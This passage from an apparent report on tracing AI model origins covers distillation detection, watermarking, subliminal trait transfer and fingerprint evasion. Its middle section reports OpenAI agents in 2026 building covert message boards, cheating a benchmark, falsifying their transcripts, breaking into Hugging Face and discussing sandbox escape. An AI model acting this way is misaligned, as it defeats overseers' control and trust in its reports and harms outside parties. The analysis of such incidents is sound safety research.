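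A watermark gives a better test if the developer has added one to the teacher's answers. One common design uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured tokens at each step, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose a favoured one. Readers don't notice, but a student trained on enough of this text picks up some of this preference. The developer can use the key to check whether the student chooses favoured tokens more often than an unrelated model would.

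In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) call watermarked text "radioactive" because training on it leaves detectable traces in a model. They could detect training on watermarked instructions with a p-value below 0.00001 even when only 5 per cent of the training text carried the watermark. Similar training methods can't easily explain such a result, because the output of a model that had never seen watermarked text would not be expected to match a pattern set by a secret key. This watermark is in the answers, unlike the marks that a developer plants in a model's weights.

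Finding the watermark in a suspect model would show that watermarked answers were used to train it, but not who collected them, because other users may have posted them online. A provider could use a separate key to watermark the answers it sends to a group of suspicious accounts. Finding that group's watermark in the suspect model would then link those accounts to the training.

Watermarks have to be in place before anyone collects the answers, and they can be removed. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed inherited watermarks by rewriting the training text or by correcting for the watermark's preference in the student model's output. Anthropic's account of the three campaigns mentions no watermark.

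### Finding the teacher from the finished model

Researchers have also tried to identify a teacher without preparing its answers in advance. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a particular teacher's answers than an earlier version of the model did.

The investigator collects answers from several candidate teachers and measures how surprising each one is to the suspect model and to the earlier version, which serves as a reference. The measure, *ℓ*, is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to each token, so a lower value means less surprise. The score is

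score = *ℓ*(reference) − *ℓ*(suspect)

Suppose Corvid's start-up has released an older version of Corvid, and the investigator compares Tarn Max with an unrelated model called Heron.

| Candidate teacher | *ℓ* for older Corvid | *ℓ* for Corvid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn Max | 1.50 | 1.10 | 0.40 |
| Heron | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Corvid assigns higher probability to Heron's answers than to Tarn Max's, but so did its older version, perhaps because Heron's sentences are simple. Between the two versions, the probability rose more for Tarn Max's answers, so Corvid is more likely to have been trained on those.

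To test the method, Rawat and colleagues trained small models on answers from three known teachers. They kept 19 students, all of which had improved on two mathematics tests. The method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19, even with prompts from a different collection than the training prompts. Without the reference, the same measure was right for only 2. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

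The method also ranked DeepSeek-R1 first among ten candidates for each of seven public models known to have learned from R1's answers. It was wrong every time when the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its written reasoning. This seriously limits its use in the disputed cases, because developers of closed models often hide the full reasoning or show only a summary.

### How often teacher detection is wrong

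Picking the best candidate is easier than deciding whether any of them was a teacher. For the second task, Rawat and colleagues look at the margin *δ* between the two highest average scores. They set a threshold *τ* using models with known teachers, then test whether the margin is significantly above it:

*t* = (*δ* − *τ*) / (*s*/√*N*)

Here *N* is the number of prompts and *s* is the standard deviation of the difference in score from prompt to prompt. In the example above, *δ* is 0.20, so with 200 prompts, a threshold of 0.067 and a standard deviation of 0.5, *t* is about 3.8. A value that high would very rarely occur by chance if the true margin were at the threshold. Rawat and colleagues correct for the number of candidates and accuse a teacher only if two separate sets of prompts give the same result.

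They measured false accusations by removing the real teacher from the list of candidates and checking whether the test named one of the others.

| Models tested | Real teacher detected | Wrong teacher named after the real one was removed |
|---|---|---|
| Students whose teacher had helped set the threshold | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| The same students, with a threshold set on other teachers | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
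| Public models trained on R1's answers | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

All six misses among the 19 students involved Llama 3.3 70B, the one teacher that doesn't write out its reasoning. The five false accusations are more worrying, because an investigator with a new suspect may not have other students of the same teacher to set a threshold with. A threshold that classified 85.5 per cent of cases correctly among the researchers' own students classified only 53.6 per cent correctly among the public models.

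Even the rows with no false positives cover too few models to rule out a false positive rate of 10 per cent or more. Every student in these experiments had also learned from some teacher, so the figures don't show how often the test would flag a developer that had trained on recent web pages but never deliberately distilled another model.

The choice of reference model can also affect the result. For one student of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the method identified the teacher correctly when the reference model had been trained to follow instructions, but failed when it hadn't. Unusual instructions to the teacher also caused errors. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote its answers in a special format, the method identified the teacher correctly for two of four students. Showing the candidate teachers examples of the student's writing raised this to three.

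*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traces steps in a student's reasoning back to a teacher, and its method could identify R1 as the teacher of a known student "to some extent". *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) presents a method meant to choose the right teacher without access to the teacher's weights. According to Rawat and colleagues, that work doesn't concern language models, so it offers little direct support for accusations about chatbots.

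### Testing the disputed models

Rawat and colleagues also applied their method to models whose teachers are unknown. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, they used its November 2024 preview version as the reference, and DeepSeek-R1 was clearly the strongest candidate for its teacher. The release dates are consistent with this, since R1 appeared in January 2025 and QwQ-32B in March.

Even if Alibaba used R1's answers, this wouldn't show that it obtained them improperly, because DeepSeek had published R1's weights and anyone with enough computing power could generate answers without an account. Tests on the finished model can support the claim about training, but showing who collected the answers and how still requires other evidence.

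The result for R1 itself is harder to interpret. OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ preview both ranked near the top, but the QwQ preview might have been trained on o1's answers. R1 could therefore have been trained on answers from either of them, or all three could be similar because they share training data.

o1 and its successor o3 use unusually many characters outside the basic English set, and the researchers also looked for this habit in other models. They replaced those characters in o1's answers with codes and measured how much more surprising the answers became to each model, again relative to a reference model. The increase was between 0.057 and 0.073 for four students trained on o1's answers, and at most 0.037 for models that the researchers didn't expect to have learned from o1.

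The value for R1 was 0.94, more than ten times as high as the values for o1's known students, so it may reflect something besides distillation. The reference was a much older DeepSeek model, which may have handled unusual characters differently. Rawat and colleagues call their results for the disputed models preliminary.

For some of the comparison models, Rawat and colleagues also assumed that models from different US companies are unrelated because legal terms limit distillation between them. But such a test is meant to find breaches of those terms. One team member works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the research. This is a reason for others to repeat the tests, though it doesn't make the results wrong, and the team has published its code.

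A developer can also use another model to improve its own without training on the other model's wording. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, which would allow DeepSeek's model to learn from the grades. Other developers can have a model write practice tasks, then train their own model on its attempts at those tasks. A test for familiarity with the other model's text could miss both methods.

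### What a student gets from its teacher

Experiments by Rawat and colleagues give some idea of how much a teacher's answers can contribute. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters scored 39.8 per cent on a test of difficult mathematics problems. It scored 53.4 per cent after training on about 1,000 answers from GPT-OSS-120B, but only 42.6 per cent after training instead on Llama 3.3 70B's answers to questions from the same collection. The questions alone therefore can't explain the larger gain. GPT-OSS's answers included written reasoning, which probably helped.

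A comparison like this is the best evidence that a capability came from a teacher, but outsiders can't retrain Kimi-K3 without Claude's answers to see what changes. A small model's gain also doesn't show how much a large, already capable model would improve. Training on a teacher's answers doesn't always help. Rawat and colleagues made 24 students and left out five that had not improved on both tests.

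A student can also acquire traits that its training data don't appear to contain. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write number sequences. After filtering out anything that wasn't a number sequence, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for the original model.

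Harmful traits could pass the same way. A teacher trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Students trained only on its filtered numbers gave harmful answers nearly 10 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of an ordinary teacher.

The explanation depends on the two models starting from the same weights. Suppose both start from weights *w*, and a small change *d* turns one of them into the teacher. For any prompt, let the matrix *J* describe how the model's output responds to small changes in its weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *Jd*. One small training step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by *ηJ*ᵀ*Jd*, where *η* is a small positive number. Multiplying this by the teacher's own change gives

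*d*ᵀ(*ηJ*ᵀ*Jd*) = *η*‖*Jd*‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about. Training on numbers can therefore move the student towards a love of owls. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, its outputs respond differently to weight changes, and the guarantee no longer holds.

The experiments fit this explanation. Training a Qwen model on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano didn't pass on GPT-4.1 nano's preferences. Preferences did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same weights. This effect therefore probably doesn't explain similarities between Claude and separately developed models such as Kimi.

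If the start-up built Corvid on Tarn and then trained it on Tarn-Free's answers to cooking questions, Corvid might become more willing to answer weapons questions, even though nobody could find anything about weapons in the training data. It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Cloud and colleagues used thousands of examples from a single teacher model that they had deliberately given a strong trait, whereas developers usually mix data from many sources, which may weaken the effect.

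## How was a technique traced as it spread between AI agents?

A model can also learn a method without training, by reading what another model has written. This happened on a large scale among OpenAI's agents in July 2026. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands and work on a long task by itself. OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can attack flawed software. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, without access to the public internet.

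Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them began leaving messages for each other on a server that supplied software packages. They used the messages to share ways of cheating on the test. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, mostly to look for information about the test.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July, based on details that both companies had found. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had used, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

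This evidence identified the culprits but didn't show how their methods had spread. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits trying to find out. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

### Matching messages to their writers

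The investigators had a copy of the main message board and transcripts of about 1,300 agent runs. The transcripts include the reasoning the models wrote as they worked, so they often show what an agent had read before it tried something and why it tried it. Collections of jailbreak prompts from public forums contain no comparable record.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues looked for points where an agent had seen the current time and estimated the times in between. For example, if an agent saw 10:00 at step 40 and 10:20 at step 80, they would date step 50 to 10:05. To test this, they hid known times and estimated them from the neighbouring ones. The median error across about 139,000 cases was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off, and the test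 provides little evidence about accuracy in stretches with few known times. The estimates can therefore date a wave of activity reliably, but can't always show which of two agents did something first.

The investigators also had to check whether any agents were missing from their transcripts. On their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. OpenAI later could trace only 25 per cent of a set of about 300 messages concerning the attack to those transcripts. For the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for runs that had used the board.

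Wijk and colleagues then picked 100 messages at random and found the exact action that produced each of 93. In their text, they say they could link six more to an agent, but their table lists seven more and one message with no known writer, which makes 101. Either way, nearly every message came from an agent in the collection. With one failure in 100, however, the share of messages from missing agents could still be about 5 per cent.

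This matching let the investigators follow a method through several agents. On 9 July, agent 49903 suggested a way to collect information about ExploitGym's scoring program. A few other agents tried it, then interest faded. A coordinating agent later read their reports and assigned the work to other agents, which recruited volunteers. On 11 July, one volunteer, with help from about half a dozen agents, obtained part of the command that started the scorer.

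### What the main figures count

| Published figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents | Agents that took part in the main board | Transcripts that mention the board |
| Over 70,000 messages and files | Separate messages, and files that agents had split into many entries | Rules that sort entries by their wording |
| About 700 attackers | Agents that attacked Hugging Face or clearly helped to prepare the attack | A language model's reading of the transcripts |
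| 9 of 30 agents | Agents with assignments that led back to one coordinator | A random sample |

Wijk and colleagues report about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, plus some entries they couldn't classify. The message count seems to exclude automated logs and messages that coordinate work, which they count elsewhere. Including both gives 70,288 messages and 5,161 files for 7 to 13 July, so "over 70,000" is correct and probably a little low.

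The figure of 700 depends more on judgement. It includes agents that searched the internet for exposed Hugging Face credentials, and some attackers may have taken part only briefly. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in.

Nine out of 30 is 30 per cent, but with such a small sample the true share could plausibly be from 17 to 48 per cent, or roughly 200 to 575 of the 1,200 agents. The figure covers all the coordinator's assignments, most of which concerned cheating on the test. The coordinator sent some assignments related to the attack on Hugging Face but did not lead the attack. Agents that received an assignment didn't necessarily carry it out.

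Tracing only the work that agents assigned to each other would miss much of the spread. Wijk and colleagues had a model analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, but did not have time to check its classifications in detail. The model found that only 25 joined partly because of an assignment or division of labour, while 97 joined partly out of interest in the scorer. Many agents probably joined after reading about the attack on the board, without another agent telling them to.

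### Copying and rediscovery on the board

The best evidence of both comes from mailboxes, places on the board where others could leave messages for a particular agent. An agent set up the first known mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent considered creating a mailbox and described it in its reasoning as a new convention. Wijk and colleagues therefore believe the second agent had the idea independently.

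Other agents used the second mailbox, and a third appeared about eight hours later. Seven minutes after that, another agent inspected the third mailbox, wrote that it would follow the new convention, and created its own. This is the earliest clear case of copying that the investigators found. The evidence for it is stronger than the evidence that the second mailbox was invented independently, because the transcript records the agent reading the mailbox it copied. The evidence for independent invention is only the reasoning of the second mailbox's creator and the lack of any record that it had seen the first.

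An agent can also be wrong about where an idea came from. The agent that founded the main board had apparently inspired others to start messaging through its own messages, but it concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, says that agents developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours. One agent had proposed the underlying idea on the main board within an hour of the board's creation. The same idea appeared on a smaller board that agents had started about five hours before the main one. The investigators can't tell which message came first because they don't know when the one on the smaller board appeared. Both messages mention a public paper, so their writers may have read the same document.

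The version of another technique that spread may not have been the first. On 9 July, an agent announced a way to falsify part of its own transcript, and by the end of the day at least 30 agents had falsified something in theirs. At least three agents seem to have done so before the announcement. One of them stopped running about 22 seconds afterwards, and the other two apparently never published ready-made code. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be why the earlier methods didn't spread, but they add that errors in their estimated times could have reversed the order.

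These agents probably rediscover techniques independently more often than people do. About 90 per cent of the 1,196 transcripts came from the same research model, and all the agents were working on similar tasks with similar tools, so the rates at which people rediscover software flaws are a poor guide. To measure the agents' rate, one could run the model many times without a message board and count how often it arrived at the same method. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated the model.

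### Had the agents learned to do this in training?

OpenAI says agents had been leaving each other notes on the package server since May, when some of them couldn't get files they needed for training tasks. By late June, agents taking the ExploitGym test were doing the same. After the server failed on 4 July, OpenAI fixed several weaknesses and switched to a fresh copy, which it says erased the old messages. On 8 July, agents found another way to leave messages there.

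The agents may have rediscovered the idea, learned the habit in training, or found something that earlier agents had left behind.

| Explanation | What would support it | What has been published |
|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery | Models with no exposure to the May notes do the same about as often | Reports of similar message boards among other companies' agents |
| Habit from training | Versions of the model trained after the notes began do it more often than earlier versions | OpenAI's statement that training reinforced the behaviour, but no such comparison |
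| Information left behind | An agent reads old messages or files before posting | OpenAI's statement that it erased them, and the founder's transcript |

The founder's transcript makes the third explanation unlikely for the main board. It shows the agent testing what it could write to the server and realising, about seven hours after its first success, that it could ask other agents for help. The new board also stored messages in a different form from the old notes, but this is weaker evidence because OpenAI's repairs may have made the old form unusable.

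Agents began their messages with "zz", an idea the founder may still have got from "zzhacked", an entry already on the server. The investigators don't say who created that entry. They saw only one transcript from before the server was replaced, so they relied on OpenAI's word that the old messages were gone.

The evidence for a learned habit comes from OpenAI. The research model's training overlapped with the period when the old message board existed. OpenAI also says that training in rare cases rewarded agents for using improvised channels, and that this probably made the idea of using them more obvious to the agents in July. But its review of one training run found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, while more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. That run may have changed what agents shared more than how often they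 communicated.

The discovery on 8 July is also weak evidence of a habit, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, and each had a one in 10,000 chance of thinking of a message board without any relevant training, the probability that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. Other agents then only had to find its messages.

Many agents had a reason to look because they had been given impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

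The published evidence isn't enough to tell whether the technique was a learned habit or a rediscovery, and both may have contributed. Testing earlier and later versions of the research model on the same tasks, with a clean server, would help distinguish the two.

A later event is much easier to explain. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model regained administrator access to the package server using secret material that earlier agents had left on it. The later agents wouldn't have produced the same secret key independently, though they might have thought of a message board on their own. OpenAI says the model they ran came from the same family as Astra, its next model, but was trained differently in the later stages.

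### When the records may be false

Many agents wanted to falsify their transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them and reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified commands or results in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. All were obvious, small-scale tests. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST".

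The true number is probably higher. The automated search missed the founder's own falsification, for example, and a more skilful one would be harder to find. The investigators argue that if agents had hidden large changes, they would expect to see some intermediate attempts too, and they found none. They also found no case of an agent successfully changing an earlier part of its transcript.

The transcripts are still useful for tracing despite falsification. The steps an agent took to set up the falsification remained visible, and agents made little effort to change their recorded reasoning. Messages on the board provide a separate check, since they would remain there even if an agent changed its transcript.

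The board is also an imperfect record. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained extensive control of the server. Wijk and colleagues saw only unsuccessful attempts to delete or edit messages, but they had no transcripts from the later period. They estimate that they have a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. The rest is missing partly because restarts erased sections of some transcripts. Agents also communicated elsewhere, though apparently much less.

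The name on a message was weak evidence of who wrote it, because any agent could post to the board under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another, and some agents began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages. By the end of that day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages, about 0.6 per cent of those sent since 7 July. The investigators had to use the transcripts to identify who wrote almost all the others.

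### A participant as analyst

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. The analysis used about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI and produced well over a thousand pages. The same model had taken part in the events, accounting for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the larger collection and about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack.

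The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data when making a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. For example, one summary didn't make clear that an agent had written a harmless-looking description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. Having another company's model repeat part of the analysis would be a useful check, if OpenAI allowed it access to the transcripts.

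OpenAI also used AI to help search more than 7 billion log entries in its investigation, according to SC Media. OpenAI's report drew partly on the outside investigators' work, so agreement between the two accounts isn't fully independent evidence. The accounts differ on some details. Wijk and colleagues say an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI says an agent found 14 that day.

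OpenAI limited the outsiders to investigating events from 26 June to 13 July and excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, so the evidence about a learned habit comes almost entirely from OpenAI. It could also remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to 30. Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment and stand by their conclusions, but admit that they chose some of the wording partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future.

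Journalists criticised OpenAI for omissions. Fortune pointed out on 6 August that the company hadn't described the earlier message-passing in a blog post or written report. OpenAI's report of 26 August covers the notes from May, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, wrote that some things were still undisclosed.

### What outsiders could reconstruct

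Some evidence of the attack was public from the start, because the agents had stored material in open repositories on Hugging Face. The security company HiddenLayer reconstructed the attack from more than 500 of these items. Its account, *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), dated 31 July, describes "an autonomous AI agent" that was apparently trying to obtain the solution to its test. The transcripts later showed about 700 agents, most of them more interested in how the scorer worked than in solutions. Investigators could learn from the public traces what had happened to Hugging Face, but could not reliably infer how many agents were involved or what they wanted.

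In September, Sydney Von Arx, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Cormac Slade Byrd published *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, a reconstruction of another episode. They worked only from the agents' posts on the wiki and acknowledged gaps in their account. They had to make an educated guess that the agents were OpenAI's, which the company later confirmed.

Willison gives a timeline of these posts. Agents began adding lists of links to a dormant German developers' wiki on 24 May and made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. On 19 June, they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and began making backup copies with names that started with "ZZZ".

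The copies resemble the "zz" messages of July, but two groups of agents could easily have arrived at the prefix separately because it was useful in both places. On the wiki, it put the copies at the end of the moderator's list. On the message board, agents usually saw entries in reverse alphabetical order, so "zz" put their messages at the top. Neither Willison's timeline nor the METR investigation shows that one group got the prefix from the other.

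## How far can an attribution be trusted?

Formal tests of descent can mislead too, because even an accurate test produces mostly false matches when real derivatives are rare.

Suppose an investigator tests 1,000 models, five of which descend from Tarn. The test is as accurate as *Stemma* was on its main benchmark, with a true positive rate of 87.8 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. On average, it flags 4.4 of the five derivatives (5 × 0.878) and about 10 of the 995 unrelated models (995 × 0.01). A flagged model therefore has a 31 per cent chance of being a derivative (4.4 ÷ 14.3).

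The same result supports a much stronger conclusion if there was already good reason to suspect the model. A match is 0.878 / 0.01, or about 88, times as likely for a derivative as for an unrelated model. In the search, the starting odds of descent are only 5 to 995. If a download log had already made descent as likely as not, a match would raise the probability to about 99 per cent. But the earlier suspicion must come from separate evidence. An investigator who suspects Corvid because it makes Tarn's mistakes, then runs a test that looks for shared mistakes, is partly counting the same evidence twice.

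The 1 per cent false-match rate is also uncertain. At that setting, *Stemma* wrongly matched at most six of 672 unrelated pairs. Six false matches would be consistent with a true rate of about 0.3 to 1.9 per cent. The chance that a flagged model is a derivative would be 60 per cent at the lower rate and 19 per cent at the higher.

### When a second test helps

Suppose the investigator runs a second test, with the same error rates, on the flagged models. If its errors are independent of the first test's, it flags 3.9 of the 4.4 derivatives and 0.1 of the 10 unrelated models. A model flagged by both tests is then a derivative about 97 per cent of the time. The table shows what happens if the second test tends to repeat the first one's false matches.

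| Share of the first test's false matches that the second repeats | Derivatives flagged by both | Unrelated models flagged by both | Chance that a model flagged by both is a derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 3.9 | 0.1 | 97% |
| 10% | 3.9 | 1.0 | 79% |
| 50% | 3.9 | 5.0 | 44% |
| 100% | 3.9 | 10.0 | 28% |

In the last row, the second test makes matters slightly worse, because it loses some derivatives without removing any false matches.

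Two tests that both compare models' answers are unlikely to have independent errors, because similar training data or an unusual prompt format could cause errors in both. Comparing the models' weights is a better second test, since shared training data doesn't make the weights match.

An investigator can check whether two tests share errors by running both on 1,000 models known to be unrelated. If each test wrongly flags 1% of them and the errors are independent, the average number of models flagged by both should be about 0.1. If half of the first test's errors recur in the second, both will flag about five models.

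The palimpsest test of Kuditipudi and colleagues avoids some of this uncertainty when there is a trustworthy record of the training order. Its p-values are exact, so an investigator can choose the false positive rate in advance. With a cut-off of 0.00001, the 995 unrelated models would produce 0.01 false matches on average.

### What cannot be identified even in principle

Sometimes an investigator has only a text and wants to know which model wrote it. *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle, 2024) examines whether unlimited text would be enough to identify the model. It uses a definition that E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967 to study how languages can be learned.

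Identification in the limit assumes that an observer sees an endless series of texts from one model, in which every text the model can produce eventually appears. The observer guesses the source after each text. A set of candidate models is "identifiable in the limit" if one guessing procedure settles on the right model after finitely many texts, whichever candidate is the source and whatever order the texts arrive in.

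| | Models differ in which texts they can produce | Models differ only in how often they produce them |
|---|---|---|
| Finite list of candidates | Identifiable | Can be impossible |
| Infinitely many candidates | Can be impossible | Can be impossible |

The top left case is the easy one. Suppose one model can produce only texts A and B, while another can also produce C. The observer guesses the first model until C appears, then switches to the second. The guess is eventually right whichever model is the source, because the second model will produce C at some point.

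With infinitely many candidates, this can fail. Suppose that for every whole number *k*, one model writes between one and *k* letter x's, and that one further model has no limit. An observer whose longest text so far has 40 x's can't tell whether the source has a limit of 40 or none. Waiting for more texts doesn't help, because the same doubt arises at every length. Cebrian and colleagues compare the limited models to fine-tunes that can produce only a fixed set of texts. Real fine-tunes rarely have such strict limits, since almost any text has at least a tiny probability.

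The top right case is more realistic, and Cebrian and colleagues show that even two candidates can be impossible to tell apart. In their example, both models write strings of x's of every length. The first writes one x 37.5 per cent of the time and two x's 37.5 per cent of the time, while the second writes one x 62.5 per cent of the time and two x's 12.5 per cent of the time. The definition allows the texts to arrive in any order, so either model's output could appear as one x, then two, then three, and so on. An observer who saw that sequence would learn nothing about how often each model writes each string.

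This result depends on someone arranging the texts to hide the frequencies. If the texts were a random sample, the two models would be easy to distinguish. An odd number of x's is 0.6 times as likely from the first model as from the second, and an even number is 3 times as likely. The first model writes odd and even numbers equally often, so 20 of its texts might include ten of each, which would give a likelihood ratio of 0.6¹⁰ × 3¹⁰, or about 357, in its favour.

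Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that random samples could reveal such differences, but their summary calls attribution in realistic settings "provably impossible, even with unlimited data", which is a stronger claim than they prove. Their worst case resembles a set of screenshots selected by NightDesk's operator, who can leave out any that would identify the model. But an investigator who can query NightDesk chooses the prompts and counts the answers, so the proof doesn't apply.

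How far an attribution can be trusted also depends on how specific it is. It might be impossible to tell which of fifty fine-tunes of Tarn wrote a text, but it might still be possible to tell that one of them probably did.

### A growing number of candidates

Cebrian and colleagues also estimate how many models could have written a text. They count *C* closed models, *O* open models and *D* datasets, and assume that each open model exists in its original form and could also be fine-tuned on any one of the datasets:

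*N* = *C* + *O*(1 + *D*)

The data come from Ecosystem Graphs, a Stanford University project that listed 359 models and 112 datasets by January 2025. The formula gives more than 30,000 candidates for that date. An exponential curve fitted to the years since 2019 has a growth rate of 1.39 a year, so the number of candidates doubles every 0.50 years (ln 2 / 1.39). If developers could combine up to three datasets, there would be nearly 10 million candidates, doubling every 0.28 years.

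These are counts of possible models. They grow even if nobody fine-tunes anything, because each new dataset adds one possible variant of every open model. If the numbers of open models and datasets each doubled once a year, their product would double every six months. The estimate also leaves out many existing models. Laufer and colleagues found 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, although not all of them produce text.

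More candidates make a broad search less reliable, but each doubling only halves the starting odds for any one candidate. The investigator then needs evidence twice as strong to reach the same confidence. A shared misspelling with a likelihood ratio of 80, as in the earlier example, would make up for six doublings, or three years of growth at the estimated rate. Finding evidence that separates one fine-tune of Tarn from another is harder, because they share most of what they inherited.

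Computing power is a smaller obstacle than Cebrian and colleagues suggest. They calculate that comparing everything US users generate in a year with every known model would take about 200 years on Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. An investigator usually has only a few suspicious texts, however, and by the same calculation a text of 100,000 tokens would take about 1.3 seconds. That is manageable even if the comparison needs several times more computation, as they say it would. But outsiders can't run this comparison on closed models.

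### When someone is trying to avoid recognition

Most published accuracy figures come from models whose makers weren't trying to hide their origin. *Stemma*'s evaluation, for example, assumes that the operator of a suspect model may know how the method works, but that nobody has changed the model or its interface to defeat it. Someone who has taken a model in breach of its licence has an obvious reason to make such changes.

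*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten recognition schemes, most of which rely on planted marks, against an operator trying to avoid recognition. The operator has the model's weights and knows how the scheme works, but doesn't know the owner's secret queries. All the owner's queries failed for eight of the schemes, and 94 and 65 per cent failed for the other two. The models remained useful to ordinary customers.

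The claim in the study's abstract that recognition failed completely for all ten is too strong. If 94 per cent of queries fail, an owner with 50 secret queries can still expect three to succeed. But the results are much worse than those from ordinary fine-tuning or merging, which the designers of such schemes had mostly tested.

Evasion makes a negative result nearly worthless, and it can weaken a positive result too. Suppose evasion lowers the true positive rate in the search of 1,000 models from 87.8 to 10 per cent. The test then flags, on average, 0.5 derivatives and still 10 unrelated models, so only about 5 per cent of its matches are correct. A secret trigger avoids this problem because almost no unrelated model would answer it correctly.

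Nasery and colleagues didn't test *Stemma*, the palimpsest test or Nikolić and colleagues' method, so it isn't clear how much those would be affected. *Stemma* suggests using private questions or a mixture of datasets, which would make its questions harder to anticipate.

Comparing weights may be more reliable against someone determined to evade attribution. *SELF* (2025) describes a fingerprint calculated from a model's weights and tests it against attempts to disguise a version of Llama 2. Fine-tuning that badly damaged the model still left its fingerprint close to the original's. Attempts to make the model resemble an unrelated one also made it much less useful and changed the fingerprint only slightly. These results are encouraging, but the method's designers ran the tests themselves, and the schemes that Nasery and colleagues defeated had also come with claims of robustness.

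### Forged claims

The accuser may be dishonest as well. A test usually measures whether two models are related, not which came first. If Tarn and Corvid match, Corvid's start-up could use the same result to claim that Tarn was copied from Corvid. According to *iSeal* (2025), anyone who can query a model can extract features like those used in naturally arising fingerprints and falsely claim ownership. *iSeal* proposes a planted mark that depends on a secret held outside the model.

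An accuser can also choose evidence that would match almost anyone. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) examined this risk in several earlier schemes, some of which assume that a stolen copy will respond to certain unusual inputs as the original model does, while an independently trained model will not. A dishonest accuser can look for inputs that make an independently trained model respond like the original too. *FIT-Print* (2025) tested three existing methods and found that false claims could make independently trained models look stolen.

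As a precaution, a developer can register its fingerprint with a trusted third party before any dispute. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes this for planted fingerprints, so that users can treat a claim based on an unregistered fingerprint as forged. Registration prevents an accuser from inventing a fingerprint after seeing the suspect model, but it doesn't show that the fingerprint is specific to the accuser's model. In *FIT-Print*'s scenario, a dishonest developer registers a fingerprint, then uses it against models that appear later.

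The third party therefore also needs to test the fingerprint on models unrelated to the accuser. If the secret queries match ten out of 50 unrelated models, a match with Corvid is very weak evidence. The third party should choose those 50 models, because the accuser could pick ones known not to match.

Other evidence needs similar checks. A developer can forge a training record, and some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts.

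### Nemotron and Qwen

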